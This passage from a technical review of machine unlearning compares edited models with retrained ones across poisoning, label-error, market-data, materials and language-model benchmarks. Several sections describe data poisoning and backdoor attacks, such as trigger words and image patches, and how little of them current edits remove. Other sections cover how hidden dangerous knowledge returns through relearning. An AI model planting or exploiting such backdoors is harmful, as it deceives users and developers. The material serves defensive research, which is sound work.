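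The separate counts fail partly because they contain too few numbers. Luo and colleagues prove a limit for tests that summarise every model with the same list of numbers and score each record by a weighted sum of them. If the score for a record may respond to other deletions at most ρ times as strongly as to its own, then covering n records takes at least

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent numbers. For 256 records and ρ = 0.1, that is 73. The separate counts provide only 30, so whatever weights the evaluator chooses, some score must respond to the wrong deletion at least 17% as strongly as to the right one. The limit doesn't apply to tests that combine the numbers in other ways.

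When a request covers several records, a test can miss a partial deletion. Suppose a developer has to delete records 1 and 2, and the test responds only to record 1. The test will look reliable if researchers check it against models that lack records 3 and 4, because it doesn't respond to those. But an edit that removes record 1 and leaves record 2 in place will also pass. To catch this, researchers have to include partial deletions when they check the test.

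Luo and colleagues also used the pair-counting test to judge edits. With 80 training steps, the best method covered 98% of the pairs when there were 16, but only 17% when there were 256. Gradient ascent almost eliminated the requested pair but distorted the rest so badly that the test also flagged pairs nobody had asked to delete. Five of the 28 combinations of method and settings covered all 256 pairs, but only after 800 steps, as many as retraining took.

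## How close edits come when cleaning out bad data

Retraining a model after people withdraw private data usually makes it slightly worse, because it has less to learn from, but retraining without mislabelled or poisoned data should make it better. An obvious way to judge an edit that removes bad data is therefore to measure how much of the improvement from retraining it achieves.

### Measuring the share of the gap

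Suppose a model classifies 70% of new records correctly, and retraining it without the bad data raises that to 80%. An edit that raises it to 76% has gained 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the gap. In general,

share of the gap = (edited score − original score) / (retrained score − original score).

An edit that changes nothing has a share of 0%, and one that reaches the retrained model's score has a share of 100%. A share above 100% means the edit overshot that score, and a negative share means it moved the score away from the retrained model's.

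*Not Every Subject Should Stay* (Vedernikov, 2026) calls this oracle-gap recovery and computes it from accuracy on new data. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) calls it closure and computes it from the error on the deleted data. An edit can reach 100% closure and still make the model worse at everything else, so closure means little without a measure of accuracy.

The ratio becomes meaningless when retraining barely changes accuracy. If retraining raised accuracy only from 70% to 70.2%, an edited model at 71% would have a share of 500%, and one at 69% a share of −500%. The random seed alone can cause differences of that size.

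The ratio is also misleading when retraining makes the model worse. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 30% of CIFAR-10's training pictures with randomly labelled pictures of other kinds of objects. A network trained on this mixture scored 95.1% on CIFAR-10's test pictures, while one retrained without the added pictures scored 93.8%. An edit meant to repair the model would therefore have a share of 100% if it lowered accuracy to 93.8%. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the added pictures still helped the network learn useful visual features, and conclude that the retrained model is a poor target in such cases.

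### Poison that the developer has found

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight editing methods against four kinds of attack.

- An indiscriminate attack alters training pictures to make the network worse at classifying pictures in general.
- A targeted attack makes small changes to training pictures, leaving their labels correct, so that the network misclassifies one chosen picture.
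- A backdoor attack changes training reviews that contain a trigger word, such as "Disney", so that a language model gives the attacker's answer whenever the word appears.
- A Gaussian attack adds faint random noise to some training records, which does no harm but leaves a trace in the model that a test can find.

The researchers poisoned the training data of two models, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a version of GPT-2 (an early language model) fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave each editing method the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training, but no method removed every kind of poison.

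The edits worked best against the indiscriminate attack. The table shows accuracy on new pictures after ten passes of editing, and the shares calculated from those figures.

| Poisoned pictures | Original | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | Retrained | Share, fine-tuning | Share, SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 86% | 69% |
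| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 89.2% | 87% | 74% |

Both shares rise with the amount of poison, but the fine-tuned model fell further behind the retrained one, by 1.5 points with 750 poisoned pictures and 2.6 points with 1,250. Its share rose because the attack had done more damage, which left more to repair. Pawelczyk and colleagues say SCRUB fails completely against this attack, which seems too harsh, since it recovered at least half of the lost accuracy. Among the other methods, retraining only the last three layers cut accuracy to 49.9% with 750 poisoned pictures, and gradient ascent cut it to 10%, no better than guessing.

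Accuracy can't reveal whether an edit has removed the Gaussian noise, because the noise never lowered it. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead use the fact that they know exactly what noise they added to each picture. They calculate

trace = (g · ξ) / (s × length of g),

where ξ is the added noise, s is its standard deviation and g is the slope of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the clean picture. If the model never trained on the noise, the trace follows a bell curve centred on zero. Training on the noise shifts the curve.

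The test used a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise. Before any edit, it flagged 2.8% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, and perfect removal would lower that to 1%. Fine-tuning left it at 2.8%, even though the fine-tuned model was as accurate as a retrained one. Fine-tuning with random noise added to each step lowered it to 1.5%, which is 72% of the way to 1%, but accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for retraining. An ordinary membership inference attack missed most of these failures.

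The results for targeted attacks are based on fewer cases because the attack worked on only about 30% of the chosen pictures. Gradient ascent removed some of the attack's effect, but it always lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of clean records would, so undoing it takes more steps than a short edit allows. The second is that the weights may need to change in directions in which training on clean records hardly moves them, as in Georgiev and colleagues' linear model. Pawelczyk and colleagues found both patterns in simple linear models. But fine-tuning on only clean records recovered most of the accuracy that the deep network lost to the indiscriminate attack, so the second explanation cannot fully account for that case.

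### Poison that stays hidden

Developers who discover an attack have rarely found all the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the task of repairing a model when only some of the bad data is known and tested it with two kinds of damage.

In the first test, researchers put a small white patch in the corner of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and gave all 500 the same label. The network learned to give that label to any picture with the patch. Retraining without the poisoned pictures they had identified made no difference when they had identified less than 80% of them, because even a hundred or so remaining pictures were enough to teach the network the same association again.

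In such a case, the share of the gap that an edit closes depends on which retrained model is used to measure the gap. A model retrained without the known poison is hardly better than the original, so the gap, which is the denominator, is close to zero. Goel and colleagues instead use a model retrained without any of the poison, known or unknown. Researchers can build that model because they planted the poison themselves, but a developer under attack cannot.

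Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the other data. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures identified, it restored correct answers on pictures with the patch, which retraining failed to do. But it also lowered accuracy on other pictures by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

SSD had no effect on the second kind of damage, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures. With the white patch, a few weights stood out, some of them about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the rest of the data, but with the cats and dogs no weight reached 200 times. The association with the patch seems to depend on a handful of weights that an edit can shrink, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread across many. Retraining, by contrast, improved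 steadily as the researchers identified more of the swapped labels.

Both of these studies date from 2024, and later methods have achieved more with a small sample of the bad data. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) worked with graph neural networks, which learn from linked records, such as the members of a social network. With only 5% of the manipulated data identified, their method recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data and did better than retraining without the identified records.

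*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the original training data at all. The developer takes a small separate dataset, deliberately corrupts its labels and measures how training on it changes the weights. If τ is that change, the repaired model is

new weights = old weights − α × τ,

where α sets the strength of the correction. The artificial corruption has to resemble the real one, so the developer needs some idea of what went wrong. When the researchers applied the method to a model trained on the standard MNIST digits, some of the first predictions to change were on training pictures with wrong or doubtful labels. The method may therefore help to find bad records as well as to undo their effect.

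Li et al. (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, estimate which training records caused a model's bad behaviour, then remove those records, for example by retraining without them. Across three attacks and three datasets, this removed the poison more effectively than the alternatives they tested. Retraining can therefore still work against hidden poison if the developer finds enough of it first.

### Unreliable people in a video dataset

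Three studies from 2026 use more specialised data to compare editing with retraining. Vedernikov studied models that judge from video how engaged a person is, a task with subjective labels. Several clips of the same person may share a fault, such as poor lighting or an unusual manner, so he removed all of a person's clips rather than single clips. He ranked the people in the training set by the model's average error on their clips and removed the one, three or five with the highest error.

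The edit changed only the network's last layers, training them on the retained clips while increasing the error on the deleted ones. Two other loss terms kept the model's weights, and its answers on the retained clips, close to those of the original model.

| Dataset, three people removed | Original | Short fine-tuning | Edited | Retrained | Share, fine-tuning | Share, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
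| EngageNet | 68.91% | 69.56% | 70.49% | 70.68% | 36.7% | 89.3% |
| DAiSEE | 64.74% | 65.08% | 66.09% | 66.20% | 23.3% | 92.5% |

These are among the highest shares in any of the studies, but the gaps are small. EngageNet's accuracy is measured on 1,071 clips of 11 people. Retraining classified about 19 more clips correctly, and the edit about 17 more, so a difference of one clip would change the share by about five percentage points. Vedernikov reports one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the edit's ranking above short fine-tuning.

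Removing more people's data did not always help. On EngageNet, retraining gained 1.02 points with one person removed, 1.77 with three and 1.49 with five. The fourth and fifth people's data was probably somewhat useful despite their high errors. Across both datasets and all three sizes of forget set, the edit recovered between 71% and 93% of the gain from retraining.

### A crisis year in market data

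Ye trained each model on five years of data to predict which of about 480 large American companies would have the most volatile share prices over the next five days. Ye then deleted one year of the data, as a firm might have to when a data licence expires, and retrained. The study used five types of model and ten random seeds for each setting, which gave 3,200 pairs of original and retrained models.

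In each of the four test years, deleting the prices from 2020, the year of the COVID crash, improved all three models that forecast well enough to be worth using. Those prices were correct, and a simple statistical model lost a little accuracy without them, so they were bad data only for certain models. Ye could not establish why.

For every other year, retraining changed the error on the deleted data too little for closure to mean anything, so Ye compared edits only for 2020. Plain gradient ascent diverged in every setting. Of the 12 combinations of three models and four other methods, only one stayed near the retrained model in all four test years, with a closure between 74% and 118% and no measurable loss of forecasting skill. It combined a model called TSMixer with an edit that minimises

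error on the retain set + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − error on the forget set).

The second term raises the error on the deleted year until it reaches 1, which is about the error of a model that makes the same prediction for every company. After that, the term is zero. For TSMixer, the threshold of 1 happened to lie between the errors of the original and retrained models. The same edit overshot with a Transformer, where closure ran from 112% to 136%, and fell short with SegRNN, at 44% to 79%. For calmer years, the retrained model's error is below 1, so the edit would overshoot there too. A fixed threshold is thus a guess at the target that Georgiev and colleagues call missing.

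Another method, TS-Unlearn, tries to turn predictions for the deleted year into random noise. That is the wrong target, because a Transformer retrained without 2020 could still rank the companies in that year almost as well as the original. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.51 for the retrained model and 0.55 for the original. As Ye pushed the predictions for 2020 closer to noise, the correlation in the test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

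Ye also shows that "the 2020 data" can mean several things. A forecast made in early 2021 uses the previous 64 days of prices, so part of its input comes from 2020. Deleting such cases as well removes about 25% more data, and retraining then raises the Transformer's error on the forget set by 0.38 instead of 0.53. An edit's closure therefore depends on an earlier decision about what to delete.

### Deletion requests that change almost nothing

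In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) deleted single records from models that predict the energy of crystals. Nothing was wrong with these records, so retraining had no damage to repair. The study shows what happens when a method designed to undo harm is applied to data that had little effect.

Many crystals have close relatives in the database, with the same structure but slightly different elements. These relatives help a retrained model much as the remaining circles did in the shapes example. In a test with artificial data, leaving one close relative in the training set cut the retrained model's typical error on the deleted record to about an eighth. Polat and colleagues call the average error that remains after retraining the "deletion floor" and judge edits against it.

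Across 200 requests, the original model's squared error on the deleted record was typically 0.93 times the retrained model's, so the two were close before any editing. SCRUB raised the ratio to 1.14, NegGrad+ to 1.65 and gradient ascent to 3.08. All three edited models ended further from the retrained model than the original was, and gradient ascent also raised the error on new crystals by 8.3%. Gradient ascent's share of the gap, calculated from these typical values, would be about 3,200%, mostly because the gap was so small.

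Fine-tuning and a Newton-style update left the model almost where it started. A full Newton step should reach the retrained weights exactly for this type of model, ridge regression, but Polat and colleagues used a much smaller one. They also derive a formula that gives the target without retraining:

retrained model's error on the record = adjusted original error / (1 − h).

The value h lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the record pulls the prediction towards its own value. The adjustment accounts for the training set being one record smaller. If the adjusted error is 0.08 and h is 0.2, the retrained model's error will be 0.10, so an edit should stop when the edited model's error reaches 0.10.

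An edit that raises the error much further cannot meet a strong guarantee of closeness. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1 and retrained models have an average error of 0.1 on a deleted record. Polat and colleagues prove that an edit that raises this average to 0.5 can satisfy the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0 only if ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6.

### Which bad data an edit can remove

Edits seem to work best when the clean data contradict what the model learned from the bad data. A network that has learned wrong labels makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, and training on correctly labelled pictures corrects them. Santana and Cordeiro compared five methods on several kinds of label error, editing for 10 passes and retraining for 200. When the errors swapped similar classes, every method except gradient ascent came very close to retraining. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs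 with about 20% of its labels wrong, the best edit reached 73.1% accuracy and retraining reached 74.2%. That edit gave the mislabelled pictures random new labels and trained the model on them along with the rest.

Clean data don't correct a backdoor or a targeted attack in this way. They include neither pictures with the white patch nor the one picture the attacker chose, so a model can classify all of them correctly and keep the fault. This probably explains why fine-tuning repaired the general damage in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests but not the targeted kind. To remove these faults, an edit has to use the bad records themselves, and it is more likely to work if their effect depends on a few weights, as with the white patch.

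The amount of bad data also matters. In *MUBox* (2025), one method maintained accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when removing 5,000.

Edits that raise the error on the forget set need a limit. Plain gradient ascent has no limit, and it did badly on poisoned pictures, wrong labels, market data and crystals. Vedernikov's edit also raises this error, but it keeps the model close to the original.

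Unlike someone removing private data, a developer repairing a model can check whether an edit has helped by testing the model on trusted, clean records, even without a retrained model for comparison. This test works for label errors and for attacks that lower overall accuracy. It would miss a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor can score just as well on clean records as one without.

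## Whether a language model that answers like the retrained one has lost the data

A language model can stop giving an answer and still hold the knowledge behind it. To check whether an edit removed the knowledge, researchers need a model that never trained on the deleted text, but pretraining a large language model a second time takes too much compute for most experiments. Two of the three benchmarks that dominate the field, according to *K-Bench* (2026), avoid a second pretraining run by fine-tuning an already trained model on extra text. Researchers then edit part of that text out of the model and compare the result with a second copy fine-tuned without that part.

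### Questions about invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so these authors could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of them. The original model is Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained for five passes over all 4,000 questions and answers. The retrained model is another copy of Llama-2-7B, trained the same way on only the retained authors.

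An answer can be right in many different wordings, so the benchmark compares probabilities instead of text. For each question, it calculates

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the correct answer, reworded.

The researchers adjust each probability for the length of the answer. They reword the correct answer because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually likely. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. If a model gives the reworded correct answer (historical fiction) a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers (such as romance) an average of 0.15, the truth ratio is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. A model that never trained on her biography might give both 0.3, making the ratio 1.

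The next step is to collect the truth ratios for all the questions about deleted authors, once from the edited model and once from the retrained one. Let F(x) be the share of a model's ratios that are no larger than x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, uses the largest difference between the two curves:

D = largest value over all x of |F_edited(x) − F_retrained(x)|.

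The test converts D into a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call the p-value "forget quality". A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure.

Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions, so it is a poor measure of the size of the gap. Suppose the largest difference between the two curves is 0.1. With two deleted authors, and so 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.99, which is almost perfect. With twenty authors and 400 questions, the same difference gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is a failure. The test also doesn't match the ratios by question, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the circle and the star.

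A ruined model can also score well. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, and its truth ratios may then look like the retrained model's. The benchmark therefore reports a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on retained authors, real authors and general facts. This score is close to zero if any of the nine measurements is close to zero.

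In the first tests, four simple edits all had a forget quality below 0.05 with two deleted authors. With more deleted authors, some edits scored well but left the model unusable. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. The example above has the same score, and its curves still differed by 0.1.

Researchers have since found further problems with the score. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* shows that the score is very sensitive to the choice of reference answers and proposes comparing the distributions of everything the two models might write. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) points out that TOFU tests models on the same questions they trained on, which may inflate the results. It adds reworded questions and membership tests.

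### How close recent edits come

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its method, DareU, trains a classifier to guess whose data an answer came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the authors whose data is being deleted.

They tested it on 20 authors from TOFU and on 400 abstracts of scientific papers, again with a fine-tuned model as the reference. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B and the shares of the gap calculated from them. Overlap is the proportion of the correct text that the model's answer reproduces in the same order. The membership score is 0.5 if an attacker can only guess which texts were in the training data, and 1 if the attacker is always right.

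| Deleted data and measure | Original | Edited | Retrained | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, overlap | 0.908 | 0.407 | 0.381 | 95% |
| Authors, truth ratio | 0.508 | 0.564 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Abstracts, overlap | 0.825 | 0.456 | 0.172 | 57% |
| Abstracts, membership score | 0.911 | 0.880 | 0.580 | 9% |

The edited model's answers about the deleted authors are nearly as wrong as the retrained model's, measured by overlap with the correct answers. However, its truth ratio shows that it still favours the correct answers more than the retrained model does. When the deleted texts are abstracts, an attacker can identify them almost as easily as before the edit. The edit also did some damage to answers about the retained authors, lowering their overlap from 0.901 to 0.797, compared with 0.917 for the retrained model.

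Lu and colleagues could not use the membership test to tell whether a model had lost the data, because even the model retrained without the deleted questions scores 0.997. They suggest that the deleted questions differ in kind from the unseen ones used for comparison, so an attacker can separate the two groups whatever the model has learned.

In one of their examples, the question is which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, a deleted author, shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model names the right novel, the retrained model invents one called "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a model ruined by editing repeats the word "keen". Invented answers reuse much of the question's wording, which helps to explain why the retrained model's overlap is high, at 0.381. An edit that taught the model to reply "I don't know" scored only 0.028, further from the retrained model than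 DareU, although it revealed less.

### Membership leakage in news and novels

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a similar benchmark from real text. One part uses BBC news articles published after Llama-2's release, and the other uses the Harry Potter books with a model that was not pretrained on them. As in TOFU, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on all the data and the retrained model on the retain set alone.

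MUSE measures how closely a model continues deleted passages word for word, and how well it answers questions about deleted and retained text. It also measures membership leakage. An attacker scores how familiar each text looks to the model, based on the tokens that the model found least likely. If someone picks one deleted passage and one unseen passage at random, the benchmark's AUC is the chance that the deleted one looks less familiar. It is close to 0 before an edit and about 0.5 after retraining. The leakage score is

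PrivLeak = (edited model's AUC − retrained model's AUC) / retrained model's AUC,

written as a percentage. Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. An edited model with an AUC of 0.3 scores −40%, because the deleted passages still look somewhat familiar. One with an AUC of 0.8 scores +60%, because the edit has made them look stranger than text the model has never seen, which also gives them away. The benchmark accepts scores between −5% and +5%.

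On the news articles, the original model had a PrivLeak of −99.8%. One of the gentler edits combined NPO with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. It cut the word-for-word score from 58.4 to 26.9, against 20.8 for the retrained model, closing about 84% of the gap. But PrivLeak moved only 4% of the way to zero, to −95.8%. Most of the copying had stopped, but it was still possible to tell from the model's probabilities that it had trained on the articles.

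Plain gradient ascent had the best PrivLeak score of the eight methods on news, at 5.2%, but the model could no longer answer any questions about the retained articles. The model also scored zero on copying and on questions about the deleted articles. MUSE counts those zeros as successes, although the retrained model scored well above zero on both.

More recent methods do better. *EvoMU* (2026) reports much lower leakage on the news articles than earlier methods, and as much retained ability as the best of them. On the Harry Potter books, several of the methods it compares against still removed most of the ability the model was meant to keep.

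Both benchmarks examine what a model writes in reply to a prompt. *K-Bench* objects that a language model working as an agent also writes search queries, calls to other software and notes on its reasoning, and that a deleted fact could still appear in any of these after it disappears from the answers.

### Why pretraining is different

In TOFU and MUSE, the original and retrained models share all their pretraining and differ only in a short final stage. Maini and colleagues chose this design because it gives them full control over what the model was trained on and lets them retrain with little compute, but they also list it as a limitation.

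Facts from pretraining usually reach a model in many documents and many wordings, and everything it learns later builds on them. A developer may be unable to list all the documents, as with the scattered copies of song lyrics. An edit that can undo five passes over a few thousand questions may therefore fail on a fact that appeared in hundreds of pretraining documents. Pretraining data could also be easier to remove, because Yu and colleagues found that the most recent training was often the hardest to remove. A good score on TOFU is therefore weak evidence of how well an edit would remove pretraining data.

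The third common benchmark, WMDP, covers knowledge from pretraining. It asks multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that Zephyr-7B, a model that researchers often edit in these tests, picked up this knowledge in its general training, without fine-tuning on the forget set. The usual test therefore has no retrained model for comparison. A lower score shows that an edit weakened the model's ability, but not how the edited model compares with one that never had the knowledge.

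A model can also score above chance without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that models could answer without reading them.

### Identical answers from different weights

A proper reference model for the removal of pretraining data must itself be pretrained, on text with that data filtered out. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models this way and used them to test whether a model that perfectly matches the reference model's outputs has lost the data.

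In one experiment, a language model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The goal was to remove its ability in Korean. A filtered model of the same design, trained on the English alone, served as the reference.

To make the test as favorable to editing as possible, they then trained the original model to reproduce the filtered model's next-token probabilities on both Korean and English text, until the difference was close to zero. This is the same idea as oracle matching, which had worked well for image classifiers. They also trained a network from random weights to reproduce the same outputs.

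The filtered model, the matched original and the fresh network now behaved almost identically. The researchers then ran a relearning test, much as Tran and Woo did with classifiers, measuring how quickly further training on Korean restored the ability. They repeated the test at several intensities and kept the fastest recovery, since a determined person would look for that too.

The matched original relearned Korean much faster than the filtered model. The fresh network relearned it at about the same speed as the filtered model. The same thing happened when the researchers instead removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

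Both networks had learned from the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The original model already had structure for Korean, and a fairly small change was probably enough to stop that structure from affecting its predictions. Further training could then reverse the change quickly, whereas the fresh network had no such structure to recover.

A small gap in outputs therefore doesn't show that two models are alike in other ways. KLoM, overlap, truth ratios and leakage scores all measure how a model behaves now, and they could all be close to perfect for a model that would regain its old ability after a little training. The (ε, δ) definition is stronger when it applies to a model's weights. A model either regains a certain Korean score within 100 steps or doesn't, so a certified edit has to produce models that do about as often as retraining does.

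The experiment's small models and large forget set limit how far it generalises. The models were tiny by current standards, and the Korean text to be forgotten made up half of the original model's training text. Few real forget sets are that large, and a smaller one might leave less behind to recover. Still, the edit failed the relearning test even though it used exact target outputs that no developer would normally have.

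### Damaging a copy and repairing it

The fresh network's success suggested a method that doesn't need a filtered model. Lee and colleagues edited the original model in an ordinary way, then trained a fresh network of the same size to imitate it, which is called distillation. The edited model no longer shows the unwanted ability, so the fresh network has little chance to learn it.

They tried this with three edits. One worked much like NegGrad+. MaxEnt made the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible, and RMU pushed the model's internal activations on such text in a random direction. With distillation, the ability returned more slowly in every case, and in some cases almost as slowly as in the filtered model.

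Distillation works only if the first edit is good. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8% on the removed ones, while MaxEnt left one with 80% and 1.3%. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model.

Distilling into a fresh network means training a whole model again, so Lee and colleagues designed a compromise called UNDO, which starts the new model from partly damaged weights.

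1. Edit the original model so that it no longer shows the unwanted ability.
2. Make a copy of the edited model, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the edited model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain set.

The second step sets

damaged weight = (1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × N,

where N is a random number, β sets the amount of noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to destroy. Take a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. If α is 0, the weights stay as they were. If α and β are both 1, nothing remains of the old weights and the third step starts from a fresh network.

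Damaging the model more makes relearning slower, but the damage also takes longer to repair, so a developer can choose how much compute to use for more resistance to relearning. In the language experiment, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while in the arithmetic experiment, meaningful gains started at about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

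At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the filtered model did, with 60% to 80% of the compute used to train that model. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it. Other methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect over 500 steps of further training.

The results were weaker on a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning for both edits they tried, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original pretraining. The 60% to 80% figure therefore comes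 from small models with large forget sets, and no one can yet assume it holds for a large model.

UNDO isn't exact removal either. The new model learns from the outputs of a model that trained on the forget set, so some of that data's influence could pass to it. As with DETER, this matters more for deletion requests than for removing an ability.

### Filtering at a larger scale

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtered biology text, made the same comparison with models about 70 times larger. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones on 550 billion tokens each, so researchers can use the filtered models as a retrained reference for knowledge from pretraining.

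The stricter of their two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biology terms. These made up about 8% of the pretraining documents, and many were harmless. The milder filter used a small classifier to decide which documents to remove from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice, so that they trained on as much text as the unfiltered model.

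The researchers also edited finished models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on unwanted topics. Before any further training, circuit breaking looked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on questions without listed options. The two approaches seemed about equal on those scores alone.

In relearning tests, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models edited after pretraining. The effect of circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers continued training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics did not rise.

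Circuit breaking made a model less able to use dangerous information in its prompt, which filtering alone can't do. Combining the two gave better protection against several kinds of attack, but no combination worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than compute. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they contain only a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

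Filtering may also work for some abilities and not for others. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts, whereas rudeness doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, a filtered model is a demanding standard for removing knowledge but a much weaker one for removing a tendency.

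### More resistant than the filtered model

A model can resist relearning more than a filtered one does, as DETER's result for models with about 1 billion parameters showed. In the smaller models, gradient ascent during pretraining also gave more resistance than filtering alone. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical articles, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone. Token filtering, Rathi and Radford's method, removes medical words and phrases within documents. The RMU column shows filtered models that the researchers edited after pretraining.

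| Parameters | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while the benefit of editing afterwards hardly changed. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression in the largest model and pretrained each model only once, so exactly how fast the advantage grows is uncertain.

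The study also confirms that a model's initial performance is a poor predictor of how fast it relearns. At 521 million parameters, the RMU model was slightly worse at medical questions than the DETER model before any further training, so it seemed to have lost more. With further training, it caught up with the unfiltered model on medical articles after 0.16 million tokens, while the DETER model took 1.58 million.

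A variant of the method is an even clearer example. Training usually keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to choose each new step. When the suppression steps shared these averages with ordinary training, the smallest model's loss on medical articles rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each kept its own averages. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of relearning, so the two models were almost equally resistant to it. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's predictions about biology.

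The filtered models in this study relearned after only about 0.1 million tokens, whereas the larger filtered models withstood 300 million, but the two studies used very different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a small model could predict medical articles as well as another small model, which probably depends largely on vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer detailed factual questions. The number of tokens a model withstands is therefore meaningful only for a particular test, and comparisons are safest between models in the same study.

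### When relearning matters

Relearning tests assume that someone can change a model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can change them, and the developer can't take them back. If the weights stay on a company's servers, users see only outputs, so two models with the same outputs are interchangeable to them. Defenders of editing can reasonably argue that the matched original in the Korean experiment would be good enough for such users. The company can also monitor requests and block some, which it can't do for copies that other people run.

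This reply requires the outputs to match on every prompt people try, including prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge, but Lee and colleagues matched their models on ordinary English and Korean text. An unusual enough prompt may bring out an ability that a model still has, and there is less to bring out of a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues argue for relearning tests on closed models for a related reason. Prompt filters will miss some attacks, so a developer who wants to claim that a model can't do something dangerous needs evidence that the ability is missing, and resistance to further training is strong evidence.

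Closed weights don't always stay fixed, either. Some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3.5 model that learned to identify Paris from distances. Developers also keep training their own models after an edit. The experiment with Wikipedia articles suggests that further training could unintentionally bring back what an edit had hidden, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after each round.

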